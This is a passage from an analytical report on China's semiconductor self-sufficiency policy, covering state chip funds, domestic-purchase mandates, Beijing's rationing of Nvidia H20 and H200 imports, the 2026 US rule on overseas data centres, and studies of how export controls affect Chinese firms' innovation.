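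DeepSeek's software suggests that a careful buyer responds to the controls by keeping both Nvidia and Huawei as options. In September 2026 DeepSeek published tools that let developers write a program once and run it on either Nvidia chips or Huawei's Ascend chips, and it thanked Huawei for technical help. The tools make it easier to switch to Huawei and to switch back. A company that expected never to use Nvidia's chips again would have had little reason to keep supporting them.

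### Interest, compulsion and hedging

The table sorts companies by their most likely reason for backing domestic technology.

| Companies | What they stand to gain | What they still need from abroad | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chip business, Cambricon, MetaX | Nvidia's customers | High-bandwidth memory | Interest |
| Naura, AMEC | Orders from factories that once bought foreign tools | Some foreign parts | Interest |
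| SMIC, ChangXin | Chinese customers who want a domestic supplier | Advanced machines | Interest in protecting chips, but not tools |
| Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent | A market for their own chips | Nvidia's best chips | Hedging, with some compulsion |
| ByteDance | A more secure supply | Nvidia's best chips | Compulsion and shortage |
| DeepSeek | Cheaper inference and a second supplier | Nvidia chips for training | Hedging |

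The top half of the table is more certain. Companies whose profits or orders grew after their foreign rivals left have an obvious reason to keep those rivals out, as Pond's work on sanctions would predict. The big buyers' motives are much harder to determine, because they could be hedging or acting under compulsion. Market sources in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) say that Chinese AI giants have bought more domestic chips while facing direct pressure from Beijing to do so. Buying more than one brand is also a sensible response to a shortage.

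The cloud companies' own chips are the clearest sign of a voluntary commitment, because those projects began before the ban on AI chips and cost money that the companies could have spent elsewhere. Their purchases of Huawei's chips are harder to interpret. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its difficulties in China were helping competitors build up customers and developers. Nvidia has a commercial reason to say so, but engineers who have spent two years adapting software to Huawei's Ascend chips would find it hard to abandon that work, even if their companies never wanted to switch.

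## How does the Chinese state pay for and enforce self-sufficiency?

The Chinese government invests in companies that make chips, and it orders other companies to buy Chinese products. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, four years before the ZTE ban, while most of the known orders to buyers date from 2024 or later. Investment gives producers and shareholders a reason to support self-sufficiency, whereas an order to buy only guarantees customers, who may still prefer foreign products.

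### The national chip funds

The state-run Big Fund buys shares in chip companies. The state has raised money for it three times: 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) in 2014, 204.1 billion ($28.7 billion) in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024, according to *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024). In yuan, the third round slightly exceeds the first two combined.

The third fund has 19 shareholders. The finance ministry owns 17.4 percent and an arm of China Development Bank owns 10.5 percent, according to the technology news site TechNode (2024). Six big state-owned banks pledged 114 billion yuan for a combined 33.1 percent, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024). The other owners include investment firms linked to local governments.

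This ownership gives powerful institutions a lasting interest in the policy because, unlike grant-makers, shareholders can lose money for as long as they hold their shares. The finance ministry's stake is worth about 60 billion yuan, so the officials who would normally question the cost of industrial policy now have an investment to protect. The banks may have had little choice about joining, so their stakes are weak evidence of what bankers think of the policy.

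The Big Fund's best-known successes are SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. Analysts expected the third fund to buy stakes in makers of DRAM, the memory chips stacked to make high-bandwidth memory, and to keep supporting equipment and materials (China Daily, 2024). In June 2026 SMIC issued new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to buy out the other shareholders of its Beijing factory company. The Big Fund, one of the five sellers, became SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*, 2026).

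Beijing is also steering other people's savings into chips. In July 2026 China Life, a state-controlled insurer, said it would put 4.999 billion yuan into a new 5 billion yuan chip fund, according to *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (Li, 2026). Bank loans to small and medium-sized technology companies are much larger, reaching 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, Triolo notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford University. That is more than ten times the size of the third Big Fund, though the loans cover every kind of technology.

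A smaller fund from June 2026 shows how investment can tie a buyer to its suppliers. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu* reports that a unit of the memory maker ChangXin holds 30 percent of the 3.91 billion yuan fund, a Shanghai government fund 20 percent, a unit of Alibaba 10.2 percent and the toolmaker AMEC 7.7 percent. Alibaba's share is only about 400 million yuan, but it gives one of China's largest chip buyers a financial stake in replacing foreign chips.

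### Provincial programmes and computing subsidies

Local governments also invest in chips, often through "guidance funds" that work somewhat like venture capital. Wuhan backed YMTC, and Hefei invested in the chipmaker Nexchip, according to *Semiconductors*, a review of Chinese-language debates (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025). These stakes give cities another reason to want foreign competitors kept out.

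In January 2026 Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, set five-year targets that include making chips and equipment at the seven- to three-nanometre level. It also listed AI processors, specialised chemicals and chips based on RISC-V, a design standard that anyone can use without a licence. Shanghai and Shenzhen had already announced similar support. Zhejiang's targets are ambitious, since CSIS says the equipment controls have in effect kept China from going beyond seven nanometres.

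Some subsidies go to the companies that use chips. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, says that Chinese AI companies receive different subsidies depending on the computing infrastructure they use, which makes the choice "a financial decision with a predetermined answer". In the earlier insurance example, domestic chips at 160 became worth buying once the risk of a cutoff passed 20 percent. A subsidy of 30 would lower that threshold to 11 percent, and a subsidy of 60 would make domestic chips worth buying even for a company that saw no risk of a cutoff, at least until the subsidy ended.

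### The plan for 2026 to 2030

In March 2026, China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030. It is the first such plan since the October 2022 controls. The plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to reduce reliance on foreign science and technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

The plan's passage on chips, in an English translation by EUCLERA, promises better manufacturing at both mature and advanced levels, and faster development of equipment, materials, processors and memory. It sets no target for localization, the share of purchases that comes from domestic suppliers. According to *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Kreab, the plan puts less weight on chip self-sufficiency as a measure of success and more on the spread of AI and computing across the economy. This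 change in emphasis may also be politically convenient, since China missed its last localization target by a wide margin.

AI has become central to the plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of it, up from six in the previous plan. Triolo writes in the same DigiChina collection that the government also intends to buy computing services and support compute leasing. These measures benefit companies that would prefer foreign chips, because government customers help pay for their data centres. Ben Murphy of CSET adds that the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose the technical approach and partners for state-funded projects.

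The industry ministry and the planning commission published a more detailed plan for electronics manufacturing in September 2026. Its aims include revenue above 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) by 2030, about 10 trillion more than now, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). The plan lists "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first among its priorities for basic industry. Analysts say this covers design, manufacturing, packaging and testing, equipment, materials and design software. Such broad support is politically useful because a rule that favours toolmakers raises costs for chip factories. If every part of the chain receives money, each is partly compensated for the rules that help the others.

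### Orders to buyers

The government has published its goals, and the existence of the chip funds is public, but it has not published its main orders to buy domestic products.

| Measure | What it does | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Third Big Fund, May 2024 | Invests in chip companies | Company registration |
| Telecom networks, 2024 | Operators must remove foreign chips by 2027 | Press reports only |
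| American analogue chips, September 2025 | Opens an anti-dumping investigation, which can lead to import duties | Commerce ministry announcement |
| State-funded data centres, November 2025 | Only domestic AI chips allowed | Press reports only |
| New chip factories, 2025 | At least half the equipment must be Chinese | Press reports only |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Sets goals | Full text |

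One likely reason for the secrecy is that a published rule forcing companies to buy Chinese machines would invite complaints under international trade law. Unpublished rules are also easier to waive or drop. But they are hard for outsiders to check, and reports about them often rely on a few unnamed people.

The best-documented order concerns chip factories. Companies seeking approval to build or expand a plant must prove through their procurement tenders that at least half the equipment will be Chinese, according to three people cited in *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a Reuters report published by Daily Sabah. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they relax the rule for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools aren't fully available. The industry ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions.

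It isn't clear whether officials measure the domestic share of chipmaking equipment by number of machines or by spending, and the two measures give very different results. Chinese tools made up about 35 percent of the equipment installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). But they accounted for only about 23 percent of spending on new equipment, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). If both figures covered the same machines, the average Chinese tool would cost a little over half as much as a foreign one. A factory could then buy half its machines from Chinese suppliers and still spend nearly two-thirds of its equipment budget on foreign ones.

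American tool bans had already pushed factories towards Chinese suppliers, and the 50 percent rule extends that shift to tools that foreign companies can still sell. Some factories are going further than the rule requires. YMTC plans to buy up to 70 percent of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers (Wang, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*, 2026). But Washington put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, so the company may have few alternatives.

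In lithography, state orders for Chinese equipment have far outrun supply. State-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, according to Daily Sabah. The orders totaled about 850 million yuan, or about two million yuan each, far too little to buy an advanced machine.

In November 2025, Beijing reportedly began requiring state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips, while officials would judge more advanced projects case by case. Duchâtel and colleagues say this followed a Shanghai pilot that required 50 percent domestic sourcing, which Beijing then extended nationwide. They expect the rules to guarantee a market for Huawei, Biren and Cambricon. The pressure on private data centres is less formal and mainly concerns Nvidia's chips.

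The telecom order reported by CSIS should be easier to enforce, because the state owns the main operators.

The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, says that Chinese leaders have not pressed developers about how they train AI models the way they have pressed them to use domestic hardware. American companies accuse several Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models. A developer can therefore satisfy officials by using Chinese chips while still depending on American models.

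### Which companies receive the support

Most governments compensate companies hurt by foreign sanctions. Jialu Li's *Sanction Busting or Industry Boosting?* examines whether China does more than that. Li took 270 Chinese companies that the United States had put on the Entity List by April 2022 and identified 4,655 of their competitors using shared contract bids, lawsuits, specialised certificates and similar products.

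Li compared companies after a listing had affected them or a competitor with companies that a listing had not yet affected. The main results were:

- Sanctioned companies and their competitors each won about 14 more government contracts in the next two years. The competitors gained even when Li left the sanctioned companies out.
- The patent office handled both groups' applications about 20 percent faster.
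- Sanctioned companies listed on a stock exchange each received about $14.4 million more in subsidies over three years.
- State-owned and private companies received more subsidies, but joint ventures did not.

These results suggest that an American listing builds support for self-sufficiency well beyond the company it names. A competitor gains government orders without losing access to American suppliers, so it stands to benefit more than the sanctioned company. The pattern for joint ventures fits Solingen's theory, since money moves away from companies with foreign partners, which would normally favour an open economy.

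Li also found that most of the extra subsidy money came through industrial policy programmes and less came through tax rebates. Many young chip designers make no profit, so a break on profits tax doesn't help them and is a poor way to win their support.

The study has two main weaknesses. First, Washington does not choose companies at random. Li found that research spending and previous subsidies both affected a company's chance of being listed. If Beijing already planned to spend more on such companies, some of the increase attributed to sanctions would have happened anyway. Second, the sample includes companies listed over human rights or trade with Iran, and nearly all the listings came before the October 2022 controls. A larger version of the study, in Li's *Navigating Weaponized Trade* (2025), uses 845,000 subsidies and 2.3 million government purchases up to 2023. It again finds that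 China subsidizes both sanctioned companies and comparable ones in the same industries.

*How China Responded to the Trade War* (Bernard, Li and Zu, 2025) found that listed companies more exposed to American tariffs received more subsidies, about 7.7 percent more for each standard deviation of exposure. The subsidies went mainly to politically connected companies rather than productive ones. Companies also received government contracts about three times larger when they operated in the purchasing government's own area. Such spending could build a strong coalition while doing little to produce better chips.

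### How support changed after 2018 and 2022

Each Big Fund has been larger than the last, but the fund outgrew the economy only after the 2022 controls. The 2019 fund was 47 percent larger than the 2014 one, while China's economy grew by about half over those five years, without adjusting for inflation. The 2024 fund was 69 percent larger than the 2019 one, while the economy grew by a little over a third. This doesn't show that the controls caused the increase, because three funds are too few to prove much and the AI boom also gave Beijing a reason to spend more.

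Before the export controls, the Chinese state mainly paid for factories. Buyers resisted Chinese chipmaking tools, which had only 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market despite years of subsidies, according to CSIS. Since 2022 the government has put more effort into guaranteeing customers. It had used public orders to build up national champions before, most notably Huawei's telecom business, but it now reportedly sets quotas for what chip factories buy.

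Better domestic products could also explain the timing, since a quota only works if suppliers can fill it. The exemptions for advanced production lines suggest that officials take this into account. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) found that Chinese toolmakers gained market share in etching, deposition and ion implantation in 2025 but remained weak in lithography. Export controls and the improvement in Chinese tools probably reinforced each other.

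### Waste, corruption and the people who pay

The self-sufficiency drive has produced expensive failures. The Wuhan government backed Hongxin (HSMC), which planned to rival TSMC and hired one of Taiwan's best-known chip engineers. The company began construction in early 2018 and closed in June 2021 without producing a chip for sale. Fraud and mismanagement had left it with a huge shortfall, according to Lim.

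In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into the head of the Big Fund and the chief executive of the company that managed its investments. Prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery in March 2024. Two months later the state registered the third fund, which Caixin Global (2024) described as a reset after the corruption cases. If sceptical officials used the scandal to argue for spending less, they failed, which suggests that the self-sufficiency coalition was strong by then. Washington had tightened its controls twice since the investigations began, which probably helped the coalition.

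Provinces have also built overlapping clusters of chip factories and packaging plants. In Duchâtel and colleagues' review, Duchâtel calls the resulting excess capacity intentional, a way to find the strongest companies before the state merges the rest. His co-author Chang thinks it comes from local officials' incentives and that Beijing does not necessarily want it. In the new five-year plan, the government promises to monitor capacity and curb "vicious competition", which supports Chang's view.

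Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina that local governments also rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking demand or the power supply. As a result, many small sites compete for the same scarce AI chips. The plan gives central planners more say over where new data centres go, so some local officials who support self-sufficiency will lose control over how to pursue it.

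Buyers face higher prices and worse products. When Huawei raises the price of its Ascend chips, a state-funded data centre that must use domestic ones can't switch to Nvidia. Taxpayers bear part of that cost, and bank customers and insurance policyholders bear some of the risk of the chip funds. Kaempfer and Lowenberg expected large, scattered groups like these to lobby least. The chip factories are few and well organized, but they depend on the state for building permits and capital, so they have good reason to bargain for exemptions instead of opposing the policy.

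## What happened when Washington loosened the controls and then tightened them?

In 2025 the United States began letting some AI chips back into China, and in November 2026 it cut off another route to them. The two changes are a rough test of why Chinese support for homegrown chips is so strong. If that support depended only on being cut off from American chips, it should have weakened once Nvidia's chips were on offer again. Chinese companies tried to buy them, but the Chinese government kept most of them out.

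### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 thresholds. The chip had too little computing power to train large models well, but its memory suited inference. On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration sent Nvidia a letter restricting sales of the chip and raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent, according to *Back to the Future*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy. Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion.

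Jensen Huang met Donald Trump on July 10, and four days later Nvidia announced that the White House had promised it export licences. The licences were slow to arrive, and in August Trump agreed to speed them up in return for 15 percent of the sales, according to *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (Smith and Burack, 2025), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

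American officials gave conflicting reasons for the reversal. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested it was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had told the Senate there would be "no quid pro quo". Either way, a Chinese buyer had little reason to think the supply was safe. If Washington had allowed sales of the chip in return for magnets, it could block those sales again in the next dispute.

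Beijing responded on July 31, when the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. At the time, some members of the US Congress were backing the Chip Security Act, a bill to make chipmakers verify that each exported chip stays at its authorised destination. Chipmakers could do this with tracking technology in the chip or with regular inspections, and Rhodium Group noted growing support for inspections. The bill did not call for a way to switch chips off, but a chip that reports its location would still worry a security agency.

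By October, according to Smith and Burack, Beijing had banned Chinese companies from buying both the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product for China. It had not ruled out the B30A, a much stronger chip that Nvidia hoped to sell next.

### The H200 in 2026

The H200 was a better offer, though the terms were unusual. Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers. But on July 14, seven months after Trump cleared the sales, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

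Chinese officials were rationing the chips. That month they reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training but should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers, and said they could ship those chips to Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

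Two people told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval for large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Chinese companies still wanted them badly. The mainland asking price for a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. They would not have ordered so many if they had come to prefer Chinese chips.

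On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended on October 25.

The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong stockpile. Sales of $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips come to $4,000 each. A year earlier, servers had sold in China for the equivalent of about $37,000 a chip, and at that price the quarter's sales would cover about 65,000 chips. Very few chips had shipped before mid-July, so most of the stockpile either reached Hong Kong in some other way or isn't there. The rationing is better documented than the size of the stockpile.

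### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips by renting them abroad. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimated that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30 percent of their AI computing power (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts leasing at 23 percent, smuggling at 22 percent and legal purchases of American chips at 18 percent (EconoTimes, *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*, 2026). Before the new rule, the institute had expected Chinese companies' overseas capacity to equal about a million H100s at the end of 2026 and to nearly triple during 2027.

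The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is aimed at this route. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details:

- The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 chips, far fewer than a developer needs to train a leading model.
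- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips among connected sites.
- Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, which means by mid-February 2027.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, except for some sales to companies with American headquarters.

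The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS. This reflects a split in the administration: *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026) describes Bessent as the leader of the camp that wants to cut China off from advanced American technology, and Lutnick's camp as its opponent. Huang, the best-known advocate of sales to China, had resigned from Nvidia on November 12 during a personal scandal. The company reinstated him on November 23, after the rule had taken effect.

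The effects went beyond chip sellers. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia.

### How Tencent and Alibaba reacted

On Tencent's earnings call on November 18, two days after the announcement, chief strategy officer James Mitchell said he saw no impact on the cloud business, which mostly runs inference and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. On training, however, president Martin Lau said the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer and that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026).

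Lau also said the controls would speed up the domestic chip industry because all Chinese companies would have to rely on it. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) likewise summarised him as expecting AI to slow down until the domestic supply chain catches up. He was describing a lack of alternatives and called the restrictions "unfortunate", which makes him a reluctant member of the self-sufficiency coalition. But a company that has to depend on Chinese chips has a strong reason to want better ones.

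Tencent's accounts suggest that it had been counting heavily on other supplies. Its capital spending rose 527 percent from a year earlier to 81.4 billion yuan. According to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on the results, heavy prepayments helped turn net cash of 58.2 billion yuan at the end of June into net debt of 13.7 billion three months later. After the rule came out, Tencent withdrew from some computing contracts it had prepaid.

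Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, sounded more confident the next day. He said chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip design arm, could already train very large models, and that the company's progress on domestic computing was ahead of plan. But he expected T-Head's production to pick up only in 2027 or 2028. Until then, cloud revenue growth might slow to between 30 and 45 percent, from 53 percent for AI and cloud in the latest quarter, and Alibaba might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so Wu has a commercial reason to praise its chips.

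The rule is harder on companies that make no chips and own few data centres. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed, because they would have to rent computing power from larger rivals. DeepSeek and other buyers already wait more than a year for the newest Chinese chips. For these companies, the rule strengthens the case for letting in the H200s at least as much as the case for more domestic production.

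### Why Beijing held back chips its companies wanted

Chinese officials haven't published their reasons, and several explanations fit at least some of what they did.

A lasting change in policy would explain why Chinese officials restricted the H20 and the H200 alike. It would also explain why, in 2024, before the American ban on the H20, the National Development and Reform Commission set energy-efficiency standards that technically barred installing the chip. Officials seem not to have enforced those standards strictly. Since mid-2025, they have also blocked Nvidia's chips and then let some in several times. They seem to have settled on replacing Nvidia but not on how quickly to do it.

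Beijing may also have refused chips to get better ones. Rhodium Group pointed out in July 2025 that if Washington loosened its limits whenever Chinese chips improved, Beijing would have one more reason to promote them. Trump cleared the H200 within months of Beijing's ban on the H20, which fits this prediction, but Huang had lobbied for that decision for months, and it also followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Bargaining explains 2026 less well, because Beijing turned away most of the H200 supply even after the better chip became available. It might have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but the reported instructions to companies mention domestic chipmakers, not a better offer.

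Fear of remote shutdown or spying is plausible for government networks, and the Cyberspace Administration raised it formally, but it does not explain the H200 policy well. Regulators told companies to keep their chips outside the mainland, and Chinese developers rented a large share of their computing power in foreign data centres. As the November rule shows, the United States can cut off a rented chip in Malaysia far more easily than one in a Chinese server room, so a government worried mainly about shutdown would have brought the H200s to the mainland.

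Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation argues that Beijing wants to push Nvidia out, but not yet. His article, as summarised by EconoTimes, says Huawei wants American chips kept out, while companies such as Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek urgently need them. In his account, Beijing's compromise is to use Nvidia's chips for training, obtained through limited imports, foreign data centres and smuggling, while reserving most of the domestic inference market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals. This theory supports Smith's call for Washington to close the remaining routes, but it also fits the evidence best. It explains the instruction to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference. It also explains the commerce ministry's protest against the rule on overseas data centres, in which the ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over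 U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Smith's theory has to explain why a government that needs Nvidia's chips for now would leave so many of them in Hong Kong. One possible reason is that the H200 is so good at inference that it would take business from Huawei at home. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, Chen Jing of a Chinese technology research institute calls inference the chip's main strength. A company that imports 100,000 H200s to train a model can use them for inference afterward, and officials would struggle to stop it. Chips rented in Malaysia served developers without taking much of Huawei's domestic business.

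Foreign data centres therefore made it easier for Beijing to protect its chipmakers. Officials could keep Nvidia's chips off the mainland without stopping Tencent or ByteDance from training models, which gave those companies less reason to fight the policy. As Chinese developers lose access to data centres abroad, the same import limits will hurt them more. Beijing may have to admit more foreign chips, if Nvidia will ship them, or accept slower progress on models.

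### Would sales have kept China dependent?

Supporters of chip sales argued that Chinese companies would stay with Nvidia if Washington let them. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that scarcity gives Huawei customers and a reason to invest more. It adds that the huge number of Huawei phones and other devices in use abroad could help the company sell complete AI systems there once its chips are good enough. The commentary therefore recommends selling China capable chips, though not the best ones.

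Smith and Burack reply that Beijing had already decided to replace foreign chips. They say it has spent more than $150 billion since 2014 on building a domestic chip industry, and that in 2020 Xi told government and industry to replace imports. They expect Beijing to drop Nvidia as soon as Huawei can take over, so they argue that any chips sold before then would only help China catch up. They also wrote in October 2025 that a ban wouldn't drive buyers to a domestic competitor because none was good enough, but Huawei was already selling about as much in China as Nvidia that year.

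Rhodium Group takes a position between these two. It thinks keeping China dependent was arguably a workable strategy until October 2022, when new controls convinced Beijing that it could not rely on its main rival. On this view, the controls strengthened the push for self-sufficiency, and lifting them can't undo that. Both Rhodium Group and Smith and Burack would have predicted Beijing's refusals in 2025 and 2026, so the refusals don't show which is right.

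The refusals count against the hope that partial sales would win China back, but they are a poor test of what reliable sales would have done, because Washington never offered any. It banned the H20 three months before promising to allow it again, and each of its offers required a payment to the US government. A buyer using the insurance calculation would have had little reason to think a cutoff had become less likely.

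How much difference sales would have made also depends on what limits Huawei. For now the main limit is production, and as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 doesn't take an order from it. Imports would still lower the prices Huawei can charge and keep engineers working with Nvidia's software instead of fixing the faults in Huawei's, but these effects build up slowly. Imports would start to take orders from Huawei only once Chinese factories could meet demand, and by then Beijing would have less need for Nvidia's chips and more reason to keep them out.

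## Do controls make Chinese firms innovate more?

Some studies find that Chinese companies spend more on research and get more patents after an American restriction, while others find fewer patents or no change. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the studies looked at different companies. A restriction cuts its target off from American suppliers, but the target's Chinese suppliers may gain the orders that American firms lose.

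### How economists measure the effect

Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patents a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022, so a rise in patents after a restriction is weak evidence that the restriction caused it. Economists therefore compare companies affected by a restriction with similar companies that were not. If companies that lost access to an American product went from 10 patents a year to 18, while the others went from 10 to 13, economists would attribute only five of the eight extra patents to the restriction.

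This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the restriction. This assumption is hard to guarantee for export controls, because Washington and Beijing often pick out the same companies.

### Companies that lost American products in 2007

The best comparison group comes from a rule that long predates the chip controls. In June 2007 BIS began requiring a licence to sell certain products to China if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. The draft rule covered 77 categories of goods, but after exporters commented, officials dropped 18 and controlled the other 59, which included a good deal of machinery and electrical equipment.

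Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the 18 dropped categories as a comparison. They took about 10,000 Chinese manufacturers and compared those that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with those that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. They followed the companies until 2013. These are the changes among importers of controlled products, relative to the other group:

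| Outcome | Change after the 2007 rule |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the United States, by value | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries, by value | −55.4% |
| Spending on research and development (R&D) | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled products | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patents | +30.4% |
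| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

Suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the lost supply, so the importers had a reason to invent. They also patented in fields unrelated to the lost goods, which suggests that many redesigned their products instead of copying the missing part. The increase began soon after the rule and lasted.

The percentages look large partly because most of these companies had done little research. Before 2007, about 12 percent of them applied for a patent in a typical year, and the rule raised that share by 2.8 percentage points. The R&D result is less certain than the patent results. When Liu and colleagues paired each importer with a very similar company, the increases in patents were still statistically significant, but the rise in R&D spending was not.

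Officials decided which products to keep on the list mainly by their military usefulness. The 59 categories may therefore have mattered more to Beijing than the 18, and Chinese programmes might have paid for research on the 59 anyway. But the groups' patenting followed similar trends before 2007, and private companies drove the increase, which both count against this explanation. The estimates for state-owned companies were also positive, but there were too few of these companies to give a reliable answer.

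### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List restricts named companies, and it has hurt many of them. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found 182 listed Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database. They compared firms added between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. After being listed, firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than their counterparts. The gap was 14 percent when the researchers weighted patents by citations.

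The whole decline in patent filings came from firms that had worked with American inventors. Firms without American partners did not file fewer patents, and by some estimates they filed more. After being added to the Entity List, companies named fewer American co-inventors on their patents and more from advanced Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea. The list restricts transfers of technology as well as goods, so joint research can be legally risky for an American partner.

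The Entity List may not be the only reason Americans withdrew. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against trade secret theft and economic espionage that probably discouraged some partnerships. Cao and colleagues compared firms within the same sector and year to limit this problem, but the campaign could still have frightened partners of listed firms more than partners of other firms.

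Firms with the largest stocks of good patents in their industry had smaller declines, as did firms in sectors where China had nearly caught up with the United States. By that logic, a ban on lithography machines should do more lasting harm than a ban on a product that Chinese firms nearly know how to make.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in R&D spending among Chinese companies on the Entity List. They compared these companies with similar ones that were not on the list, using manufacturing and information technology companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. Total assets fell by about 6 percent at the companies on the list.

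That fall in assets may explain why several earlier studies, which measured R&D as a share of assets, reported that the Entity List had increased innovation. If a company spends 6 yuan on R&D for every 100 yuan of assets, and its assets shrink to 94 yuan, the ratio rises from 6 percent to about 6.4 percent even though its R&D spending hasn't changed.

Hayakawa and Yang could follow companies for only about a year after Washington listed them, which is too short to detect a new chip design. They did find that the effects depended on how strictly Washington treated a company. Companies that might still get licences case by case built up inventories, while those facing almost certain refusal received more government subsidies. Across both groups, subsidies rose by about 23 percent.

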